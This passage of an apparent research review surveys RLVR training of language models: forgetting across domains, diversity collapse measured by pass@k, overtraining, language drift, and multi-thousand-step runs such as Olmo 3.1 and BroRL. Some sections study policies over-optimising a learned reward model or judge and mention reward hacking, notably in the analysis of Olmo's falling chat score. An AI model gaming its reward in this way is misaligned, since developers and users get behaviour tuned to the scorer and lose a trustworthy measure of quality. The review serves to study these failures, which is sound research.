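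A mixture protects other skills by including them in training, so that losing them lowers the reward. Both studies tested their mixed models only on the kinds of task in the mixture, so they don't show whether a model trained on maths, science and logic keeps its French better than one trained on maths alone. For skills that no verifier can check, the chat training in *Where and What to Reward?* may be a better addition, because it improved open-ended tasks as well as maths and code. However, it reintroduces a learned reward model, which the policy can over-optimise.

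A developer who trains in stages must also decide which checkpoint to carry forward. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on code, maths, question answering and creative writing in turn, and at each stage keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score in the current domain. That is a natural rule for measuring how much the stages interfere, but it ignores losses in earlier domains. A developer who used it to build a product could carry forward a maths checkpoint that had lost much of its coding ability, even if a checkpoint from 100 steps earlier was almost as good at maths and had lost much less.

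## Overfitting and loss of variety within the trained domain

A policy trained on maths can improve on its training problems without improving on new maths problems. It can also become more reliable on a single attempt while solving fewer problems when given many attempts at each. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, observed both in one run. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition maths problems and tested it on the training problems and on 821 others from the same collection.

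| Step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose by about 15 points on both the training problems and the new ones. Over the next 300 steps, it rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones. At 128 prompts per step, the run made about 29 passes over the training set, so much of the late gain probably came from learning those particular problems.

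Pass@256 fell on both the training problems and the new ones. By the end of training, the policy solved about 43 fewer of the 821 new problems in 256 attempts than the starting model did. Memorisation alone can't explain both drops, because memorising the training answers should raise pass@256 on the training problems.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in released models for maths and code, and in a model they trained on maths problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, while a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a batch of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. Yue and colleagues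 conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

They also tested three changes that might have preserved that range. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly at high k, but the base model still scored higher. They stopped that run at 220 steps to save compute, so the shorter training may account for some of the improvement. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. This is surprising, because a penalty on drift should help preserve the starting model's variety, and the test would be worth repeating before anyone relies on the result. Finally, they made the trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little, so low entropy seems to explain only part of the loss.

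### Twenty passes over the same problems

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied when in a run variety is lost. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set (about 7,500 problems) for 20 epochs of about seven steps each, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

Success on the training problems and on a validation set both improved until epoch 5. Between epochs 5 and 20, training success rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while validation pass@1 stayed at around 72%. Training was increasingly spent on problems the policy could already solve, as the share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3% during the run.

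The later epochs did more damage on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. These are the averages:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7 | 70.6 |

Over the first five epochs, pass@1 rose by almost 11 points and pass@256 fell by 4.5 points. Over the next fifteen, pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by about another 4.5 points.

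### Why one success in eight saturates pass@256

Let p be the chance that one attempt solves a given problem. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Differentiating with respect to p gives the marginal value of making the policy more reliable on that problem:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 1 this is always 1, so an improvement counts equally on every problem. For k = 256 it depends heavily on p:

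| p | Pass@256 | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 256 |
| 0.1% | 23% | 198 |
| 1% | 92% | 20 |
| 5% | 99.9998% | 0.0005 |
| 12.5% | almost exactly 100% | 0.0000000000004 |

If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts and its true success rate is also 12.5%, the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is about one in 700 trillion. Further training on the problem could still raise pass@1, but it could barely raise pass@256. Chen and colleagues call updates "overtraining" when they can no longer improve the measure in question. By that definition, most updates in a standard run are overtraining for pass@256, even in the first epoch.

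However, p may be far from 12.5% even after one success in eight rollouts. A problem with a true rate of 0.1% produces at least one success in eight rollouts about 0.8% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 23%. Eight failures are also ambiguous, because a problem with a 5% success rate produces them 66% of the time, although its pass@256 is almost 100%. To allow for this uncertainty, Chen and colleagues treat every value of p as equally likely before seeing the rollouts. The expected marginal value is then 8.73 after no successes, 0.27 after one, and less than 0.01 after two or more.

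The calculation explains why most updates do not help pass@256, but not why pass@256 falls. New problems receive no updates of their own, so the fall on them must come from updates on the training problems, which change the weights the model uses for both. Tomihari's kernel analysis suggests one possible mechanism. Rewarding an output for one prompt can make the policy more confident on others, and on a hard problem it may become more confident in a wrong answer.

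### Problems gained and lost

Chen and colleagues followed 976 problems from three benchmarks through the run. The starting model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and never solved the other 265. At epoch 2, the policy solved 70 of those 265. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Some of these changes are luck, because a model with a tiny chance of solving a problem can succeed in one test and fail in another. If the success rate has not changed, each correct sample is equally likely to appear in either test, so five correct samples would all appear in the later test only about 3% of the time.

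By that standard, the evidence for new ability is weak. Of the 38 problems gained by epoch 20, 21 had a single correct sample and only three had five or more. The evidence for losses is stronger, because the starting model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times. Chance alone should also produce about as many gains as losses, but there were four times as many losses.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained separate policies, each updated only on problems with a particular number of correct rollouts. The policy updated on problems with no correct rollouts ended with a higher pass@256 than the starting model on difficult benchmarks. Policies updated on problems with more correct rollouts tended to do worse, and the decline grew with the number of correct rollouts.

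They take this as evidence that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve. But the successful policy was trained without any correct answers to reinforce. GRPO would have learned nothing from these problems, because it scores each rollout relative to its group and every rollout was wrong. The experiment instead gave each wrong rollout a reward of −1 without that comparison. The updates could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which shifted probability to all other answers, including correct ones that the starting model rarely gave. Pass@256 can therefore rise without the policy learning a new method.

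### Stopping early and skipping solved problems

If the later epochs add little, a developer can stop sooner, or keep training but skip problems that the policy can already solve. For the second option, Chen and colleagues propose Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by its expected marginal value and drops those whose value is too low. They calculated the weights for pass@16, not pass@256, so problems with up to three successes in eight still counted. They compared both options with 20 epochs of a method that already preserves some variety by giving correct rollouts less weight than wrong ones.

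| | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | MinervaMath pass@1 | MinervaMath pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Stopped at epoch 5 | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Gating, 20 epochs | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Stopping at epoch 5 recovered much of the lost pass@256 but lowered pass@1 by two to three points. In the standard run, the fifteen epochs after epoch 5 had added only 0.4 points to pass@1, so the loss in pass@1 from stopping early depends on the training method.

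Gating did better than early stopping on all four measures, but it also lowered pass@1. It scored 75.6% on MATH-500, compared with 77.5% for GRPO, and 37.1% on OlympiadBench, compared with 39.6%. It doesn't reduce sampling either, because whether the trainer skips a problem depends on that problem's rollouts.

Each method had only one training run. Two sets of scores for the same 20-epoch baseline differ by up to a point, so gating's 0.2-point lead over the starting model on MinervaMath is too small to show an improvement. Gating seems to have preserved the range of problems the model could solve on these two benchmarks rather than widened it. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems.

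### More training reward without better test results

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* describes another mismatch between training and test results. In its experiment, GRPO is paused every ten steps, and the change in each weight matrix since the starting model is split into components by singular value decomposition. Only the largest component is kept, and training resumes from the starting model plus that component.

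The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and an 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Ordinary GRPO reached a clearly higher training reward than the interrupted version, but their test accuracy was nearly the same. The paper calls this implicit reward overfitting, because some of the changes that raised the training reward did not help on new problems. The interruptions could also have lowered the training reward by disrupting the model every ten steps, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra reward was overfitting.

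Interrupting training in this way is not a good remedy, because both models scored much worse on a safety benchmark afterward than they did after ordinary GRPO. The paper suggests that the discarded components help preserve abilities outside the trained task.

### Reasoning that settles into a few patterns

Pass@k measures only whether answers are correct, so it can't detect a policy reaching the same answer in fewer ways. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model for 200 steps, or about six epochs, and sampled 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems at several checkpoints. The solutions became more similar in wording and meaning, and agreed with one another more. This happened even with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that relaxes the clipping rule to encourage exploration.

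They then looked for three-word sequences that appeared in at least half of the solutions to a problem. Among these, stock phrases and restatements of the question became more common, but equations and other working increased fastest. By the end, most problems had two to four groups of similar solutions, so the policy had narrowed its reasoning, but not to a single solution.

The narrowing was stronger on training problems than on new ones:

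| | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reasoning sequences, step 50 | 856 | 840 |
| Repeated reasoning sequences, step 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 |
| Problems with at most two groups of solutions | 45% | 22% |

Training problems and new problems were almost level at step 50, which makes it less likely that the later difference comes from the choice of problems. The increase on new problems was about 70% of the increase on training problems, so most of the narrowing was a general change in how the policy reasons, and the rest was specific to problems it had practised.

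Zhang and colleagues used that difference to infer whether a model had trained on a given problem, by measuring how closely its most similar solutions matched. Across eight models, the method ranked a training problem above a new one 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Rewording the problems made almost no difference in the one model they tested this way, so that model had not just memorised a response to particular wording.

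### Reasoning text that drifts from ordinary language

A verifier that checks only the final answer does not directly limit how the policy writes its reasoning, so the text can become repetitive or harder to understand. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small base models on GSM8K, each five times with RLVR and five times with SFT on written solutions. In one example, the reasoning from an RLVR-trained model mixed up the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

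To test how easy the reasoning was to follow, other models were given part of it, without the question, and asked to guess the final answer. With Llama and Gemma models, the guesses were worse from the RLVR model's reasoning than from the SFT model's, even when the two models had similar accuracy. Models from other RLVR runs were also worse at following the reasoning than models from other SFT runs, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own way.

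RLVR produced almost no extra drift in Qwen. Before training, the model could already solve about 61% of the problems, but it often continued past the answer and invented another question, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma initially solved fewer than one problem in ten and had more to learn. Sullivan and Koller therefore argue that drift occurs when a task requires new behaviour, but they tested only three models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on one dataset, which is not enough to establish this.

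Sullivan and Koller also prove that RLVR allows unlimited drift, that SFT does not, and that limiting drift limits the maximum reward. The last result does not show that readable reasoning must be less accurate, because they define drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, including the final answer. People sometimes answer incorrectly, so a model that explained everything in perfect English and was always right would have infinite drift by this definition. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested this experimentally, but they cite a report that penalising DeepSeek-R1-Zero for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable and its performance worse.

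### Entropy and accuracy

Narrower output usually means lower entropy, and some researchers have tried to predict accuracy from entropy. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Cui and colleagues suggesting that a policy improves by using up its entropy, so improvement stops when none is left. If so, a developer could treat entropy as a limited supply and track how fast a run uses it.

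Yao and colleagues' own runs suggest that the relationship between entropy and accuracy depends on the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set with ordinary GRPO and with a version that only makes below-average rollouts less likely, without reinforcing the better ones. Ordinary GRPO sharply reduced entropy on the test problems. With the modified version, entropy fell at first and then rose well above the starting model's. Both reached similar accuracy, so reaching a given accuracy does not require a fixed loss of entropy. The entropy budget may still be a useful description of ordinary GRPO, where entropy tends to fall as accuracy rises.

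### Shrinkage followed by expansion

Some studies find that RLVR narrows what a model can solve, while others find that long training widens it. Yao and colleagues also argue that both happen, at different stages of a run. Their expected update is equivalent to the policy-gradient rule of probability × (reward − mean reward), and a small example shows how it can produce two stages.

Suppose a policy can begin a solution in three ways. A leads to a correct answer half the time, B always does, and C never does. The policy rarely uses B at first. With a step size of 1, the rule changes their logits as follows:

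| | Early probability | Early change | Later probability | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +0.120 | 98% | 0 |
| B | 1% | +0.007 | 1% | +0.005 |
| C | 49% | −0.127 | 1% | −0.005 |

Early on, A gains far more than B. Once A dominates, the mean reward is close to A's reward, so A stops gaining. B's reward is still above the mean, so B starts to catch up. Yao and colleagues call the first stage exploitation and the second exploration.

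The second stage happens only if B receives a higher reward than A. If both always led to correct answers, a verifier would score them equally, and the reward would not help B's probability catch up with A's. The policy must also keep sampling B, and it may stop if B's probability falls further during the first stage.

Their experiments with language models compare different training methods and do not show a single run that loses solvable problems and later gains new ones. The run by Chen and colleagues showed the opposite order, with the policy solving the most new problems early on and then accumulating losses. That run lasted only 140 steps, so it may have ended before the second stage. But the two-stage account does not predict when that stage should begin, which makes it difficult to test with a short run.

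### Does high-k pass@k measure ability?

Researchers agree that pass@256 often falls during RLVR, but disagree about whether the model has lost an ability or only some of the variety in its answers.

Yue and colleagues have good evidence that the base model's extra successes are not just lucky guesses. They read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Results on AIME 2024 were similar but less clear, as the base model had sound solutions to five of six problems and the trained model to four of six. The base models also overtook the trained ones on code, which is even harder to guess because a program must pass every unit test. Sampling a few hundred attempts is also practical, so someone could obtain these solutions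 in practice.

The main counterargument, based on a calculation by Chen and colleagues, is that average pass@256 can fall even when a model has learned a great deal, so a lower score is not evidence that it has learned nothing new. Raising the success rate on one problem from 5% to 95% barely changes that problem's pass@256, while lowering the rate on another from 1% to zero cuts its pass@256 from 92% to zero.

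Pass@256 is especially misleading on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing would score almost 100% with 256 attempts. In Yao and colleagues' test on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, GRPO raised pass@1 from 28.1% to 40.1% but lowered pass@256 from 100% to 90.6%. The drop in pass@256 means that the trained model kept giving wrong answers to a few questions, not that it had lost the ability to solve them.

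The result also varies between studies. Yao and colleagues found that GRPO matched or exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Chen and colleagues used the same starting model and training set but found a drop from 53.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2025. The drop amounts to only two problems, and the starting model's score differed by the same amount between the two studies.

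For tasks where a model is unlikely to guess the correct answer by luck, pass@256 is a reasonable measure of what a search could find. Its practical value depends on whether anyone can identify the correct answer among the 256 attempts. A programmer with good unit tests can do this, so losing rare solutions makes the model less capable for that use. Someone who asks a medical question once is unlikely to see a correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts. Rare solutions also matter for later training, which can reinforce only the correct answers that the model samples.

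Yue and colleagues' finding that pass@256 falls is better supported than their broader claim that the starting model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Most of their comparisons fit the broader claim, but they leave open whether training at a much larger scale could take a model past that limit.

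## What happens in runs of thousands of steps

Most of the runs described so far lasted a few hundred steps, which is too short to show whether long training widens what a model can do. Several groups have trained models for thousands of steps. In most of their runs, accuracy on the kind of task used in training kept rising for much longer than would be expected from the shorter runs, but the gains shrank over time. Few of these groups tested their models outside the training domains.

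### A smooth curve over 7,400 steps

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours. Their recipe, ScaleRL, has no KL penalty. They held out 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 problems and measured the policy's pass rate on them every 100 steps. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

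R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the amount of compute that brings half the eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. For the long run, A was 0.645, B was 1.70 and C_mid was about 10,900 GPU-hours. Putting those values into the formula gives the share of the eventual gain at each point:

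| GPU-hours | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The second half of the run used as much compute as the first and produced about 5% of the gain. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half alone, and it predicted the second half closely. Thousands of extra steps therefore need not harm performance, at least on new problems of the kind used in training.

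Some choices changed the ceiling itself. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised A from 0.61 to 0.645, which exceeds the 0.02 difference that the researchers treat as noise. The larger batch was slower at first, so a short comparison would have favoured the smaller one. Dropping problems once the policy solved them at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling, which fits the overtraining study's finding that practice on solved problems adds little.

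The sigmoid describes the pass rate on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. It can rule out simple memorisation, but it doesn't measure performance on other tasks. Even within maths, runs with smaller batches stopped improving early on separate benchmarks while their held-out pass rate kept rising. Khatri and colleagues report that the two measures usually move together, and they leave a full study of generalisation to others.

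They also found that entropy was a poor predictor of benchmark performance. Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at almost the same rate per step, but the larger batch size gave much better benchmark results throughout.

A GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. When 10% to 15% of rollouts were cut off this way at a batch size of 768, performance typically fell and did not recover. A late fall in scores can therefore be a breakdown in training rather than overfitting, and the share of cut-off rollouts helps tell the two apart.

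### Progress after training accuracy reaches its maximum

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* that more steps can help even after a policy solves all its training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single maths problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch, with eight rollouts per copy. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, about the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

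Accuracy on the training problem was close to 100% before step 100. With one problem, the benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

A policy that is nearly always right still gets some signal from GRPO. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of the groups of eight, or roughly ten of the 128 groups at each step, contain at least one wrong rollout. But much of the later progress seems to have come from a separate loss term that rewards higher entropy. Without it, benchmark scores improved little after step 150. The entropy term alone, with no reward for correct answers, raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4%. That suggests the model already had most of the ability and needed to use it more consistently. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gains to better answer format.

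The policy eventually overfit its one training problem, after 1,400 to 1,800 steps and more than a million rollouts. Its reasoning on that problem became a mix of correct working and meaningless text in several languages. It still wrote normal solutions to test problems, and it scored 74% on MATH500 at step 1,860. Strange output on a training problem is therefore weak evidence that performance elsewhere has suffered.

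In the run on 1,209 problems, by contrast, benchmark scores stopped improving after about step 1,000 and began to fall, although training accuracy was still rising at step 2,000, after about 200 passes over the data. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions used to test transfer, the starting model scored 48.0%, the policy trained on 1,209 problems 42.2%, and the best policy trained on one problem 55.8%. Training on 7,500 problems from a different collection gave 51.6%, so the number of problems does not explain the pattern.

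In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) also report curves that had not flattened, but over hundreds of steps rather than thousands. They "mid-trained" base models on about 27 billion tokens of maths, code, science and general text, then trained them with reinforcement learning. One of these models continued to solve problems that it could not solve at the start. Most of the change in its weights came in the first 200 to 400 steps, so fairly small later changes can still matter.

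The starting model mattered more than the reinforcement-learning data. Changing the mix of reinforcement-learning problems moved the average score by less than two points, whereas adding science to mid-training led to gains of 17 to 28 points on a graduate-level science test during reinforcement learning. Most of the base models that skipped mid-training stayed near zero on AIME. A longer run may help such a model less than better preparation would.

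### Olmo 3.1 gains on reasoning and loses on chat

The run that produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is one of the best-documented long runs because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI published scores for many kinds of task. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they first released a model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to step 2,300, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. They stopped because compute was limited, and they say performance had not fully levelled off.

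| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Step 750 | Step 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (new kinds of instruction) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
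| Safety | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended chat) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Stopping at step 750 would have missed most of the gain on AIME and more than half of the gain on IFBench. The safety score also rose by almost 15 points in the extra steps, even though safety was not one of the four domains in the training mix, but the chat prompts may have included some on safety. This is strong evidence against a general rule that a few hundred steps are enough.

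PopQA fell by 5.1 points in the first 750 steps and by only one more in the next 1,550. The model may have forgotten facts or become less willing to guess. AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges replies to ordinary requests, fell by 4.4 points in the first period and another 5.1 in the second. It ended at 69.1%, the same score as before DPO, so reinforcement learning had erased all of DPO's improvement. Repeated AlpacaEval runs of the same model differ by only about 1.2 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the fall.

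The chat loss was larger in AIML-TUDA's 1,850-step continuation of the 7-billion-parameter model. That model had already completed about 1,500 steps, or one pass over the data, and the continuation added roughly one more. The full set of changes was:

| Benchmark group | Change |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | +6.6 |
| Safety | +3.8 |
| Reasoning | +0.9 |
| Maths | −0.5 |
| Knowledge | −0.5 |
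| Coding | −1.6 |
| Chat | −10.5 |

This model's chat score rose slightly during the original run, from 50.6 to 52.1, before falling to 41.6. It is a clearer example of a gain that reversed with further training, because the 32-billion-parameter model's chat score fell from the beginning. The larger model also gained more from the extra training. Its AIME score improved by four to six points, while the 7-billion-parameter model's maths score hardly changed.

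### Why the chat score fell

The decline in chat performance in the Olmo runs can't be treated simply as negative transfer from maths and code, because the runs also trained on chat. About a fifth of the prompts in the mix (21,387 of 104,869) belonged to a category called general chat. A third of those were university exam questions with known answers, and the rest came from collections of ordinary requests. Instead of a verifier, a separate language model, Qwen3 32B, gave each reply a reward between 0 and 1, in some cases by comparing the reply with a reference answer.

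The policy may have over-optimised that judge by learning habits that Qwen3 32B rewards but AlpacaEval's judge does not. Or training on the other four-fifths of the prompts may have made the model worse at chat. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, the chat score fell as the instruction-following score rose. A reply that obeys five constraints on length, wording and layout can be correct but unpleasant to read.

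Over-optimisation seems more likely than interference from the other domains to have caused at least part of the loss. If Qwen3 32B had scored the worsening replies lower, the reward on a fifth of the prompts would have fallen, and training would have counteracted the decline. Rising judge scores on new chat prompts during the extra steps would point to over-optimisation, and falling scores would point to interference.

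Ettinger and colleagues argue that mixing domains can prevent over-optimisation. In their comparison, a model trained on the full mix improved at following instructions about as much as one trained on instructions alone, and it kept its chat score. But the continuation at Darmstadt used the same mix and lost 10.5 points on chat, so mixing may only postpone the problem. The mixed runs also had lower training rewards in each domain than the single-domain runs. Ettinger and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less reward hacking, but a simpler explanation is that the mixed runs had practised each domain less by any given step.

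### A plateau after 3,000 steps

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is NVIDIA's recipe for long training runs. It discards prompts on which all rollouts get the same reward, relaxes the clipping rule to encourage exploration, and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent policy. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had nearly stopped after 3,000 steps of ProRL training on maths, code, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and other generated reasoning problems.

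Training continued in two runs, one with the original 16 rollouts per prompt and the other, called BroRL, with 512. Both allowed rollouts up to twice as long as before.

| Training | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at step 3,000 | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts, 225 more steps | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 more steps | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
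| 512 rollouts, 107 more steps | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 rollouts, 134 more steps | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 more steps | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 rollouts, maths was flat after the first 225 steps and the Reasoning Gym score lost most of its small gain. This is weak evidence of a general decline, although Liu and colleagues describe it as degradation. Maths fell by 0.06 points and code was still improving. The drop on Reasoning Gym came almost entirely from one of its 11 categories, algorithmic problems, where the score rose from 55.3% to 58.2% and then fell to 55.6%. With equal weight for each category, the Reasoning Gym average would have been almost unchanged between the two checkpoints. The final score was still slightly above the score at step 3,000.

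The run with 512 rollouts did better on all three averages in less time. It was already ahead after 98 hours, when it had generated about 11.2 million rollouts, compared with 10.4 million by the end of the other run. But in a paired test on more than 10,000 problems, at equal compute, its advantage was only 0.33 percentage points, which is statistically convincing but which few users would notice. Nearly all of the 1.34-point gain in maths over the checkpoint came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, while scores on AMC and MATH fell slightly.

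All the scores in the table are also for kinds of task in the training mix. The experiment shows how to improve scores further in the training domains after they have levelled off, but performance on other tasks could have risen or fallen.

### Why more rollouts could restart progress

Sampling more rollouts per problem makes it less likely that they all get the same reward. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 15% chance of containing a correct one, and a group of 512 has a more than 99% chance. In the BroRL experiment, the share of rollouts useful for training rose from 41% to 62%. Other long runs can stall when too few groups have differing rewards. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent, rewarded only for correct final answers, that levelled off around step 2,000, below a smaller published agent. The paper attributes this partly to the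 many questions on which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed.

Liu and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on the probability of answers that the policy could have given but did not happen to sample. They consider one update to a policy that chooses a single token, where some tokens are correct and the others are wrong. Their mass-balance theorem gives the change in the total probability of the correct tokens:

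change = (η ÷ N) × [(r₊ − S) Q₋ A + (S − r₋) Q₊ B + S (Q₊ U₋ − Q₋ U₊)]

- η is the learning rate and N is the number of rollouts.
- r₊ and r₋ are the rewards for a correct and a wrong token.
- Q₊ and Q₋ are the total probabilities of all correct and all wrong tokens.
- A and B are the sums of the squared probabilities of the correct and wrong tokens that the policy sampled.
- U₊ and U₋ are the same sums for the correct and wrong tokens that it did not sample.
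- S is the sum of probability times reward over the sampled tokens.

The first term is the benefit of making sampled correct tokens more likely, and the second is the benefit of making sampled wrong tokens less likely, so neither can be negative. The third term comes from unsampled tokens, which have a reward of zero in the theorem. When S is positive, a reward of zero is below average, so the update lowers the logit of every unsampled token, and it lowers the logits of the most likely ones most. A likely correct token that was not sampled can therefore lose probability, while unlikely wrong tokens gain some.

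Suppose one correct token has a probability of 0.5, another has 0.1, and twenty wrong tokens have 0.02 each. Correct tokens earn 1 and wrong ones −1. The policy draws two rollouts and gets the less likely correct token and one wrong token. S is then 0.1 − 0.02, or 0.08. Without the factor η ÷ N, the three terms are 0.0037, 0.0003 and −0.0076, which add up to −0.0037. The policy has become less likely to be correct, even though the verifier made no mistake, because the update lowered the probability of the more likely correct token, which was not sampled.

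A token with a probability of 50% is absent from a quarter of groups of two rollouts, but from only about one in 65,000 groups of 16. A rarer token, with a probability of 5%, is absent from 44% of groups of 16 and almost never absent from a group of 512. As the group size N grows, the third term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the two helpful terms. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, some correct tokens lost probability when groups were small, but none did when groups were very large.

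The theorem gives a plausible reason for a plateau, but it covers only one update, one token and the prompt being trained on.

### Resetting the reference model

ProRL's resets also have a theoretical justification. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a policy can become less likely to give the best response even as its average reward rises, and that this can nearly halt training.

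Suppose a starting model gives the best response, with a reward of 1, 10% of the time, a slightly worse one, with a reward of 0.9, 80% of the time, and one with no reward the remaining 10%. One policy-gradient step of size 1 raises the average reward from 0.82 to 0.83, but the probability of the best response falls to 9.7%. The second-best response gains more because it is much more common.

Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet training needs an exponentially large number of steps to reach near-perfect reward. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't help, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy is also too weak to stop the early loss. Resetting the reference model allows a strong penalty in each stage, so the policy improves in small, safe moves. They prove that, in a simplified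 model of a network, several algorithms with resets avoid the problem.

That work compares resets with a fixed reference only in a small simulation, so it does not show how much resets help a language model. The mechanism in the example also depends on partial credit. With a yes-or-no reward and a separate parameter for each output, an exact gradient step always raises the total probability of correct outputs. Resets may therefore be less necessary in a long maths run with a simple verifier than in a run with graded rewards.

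### Tested and untested differences between the runs

The long runs differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say why some kept improving and others levelled off.

| Run | Total steps | Training tasks | Rollouts per prompt | Reference model | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 3,535 | Five families | 16 | Reset periodically | Almost flat |
| BroRL | 3,191 | Five families | 512 | Reset periodically | Small gains |
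| Olmo 3.1 7B | 3,350 | Maths, code, instructions, chat | 8 | None | Instructions up, chat down |
| ScaleRL | 7,400 | Maths | 16 | None | Close to its ceiling |
| One-example training | About 2,000 | One maths problem | 8 | Fixed | Still improving on other maths |

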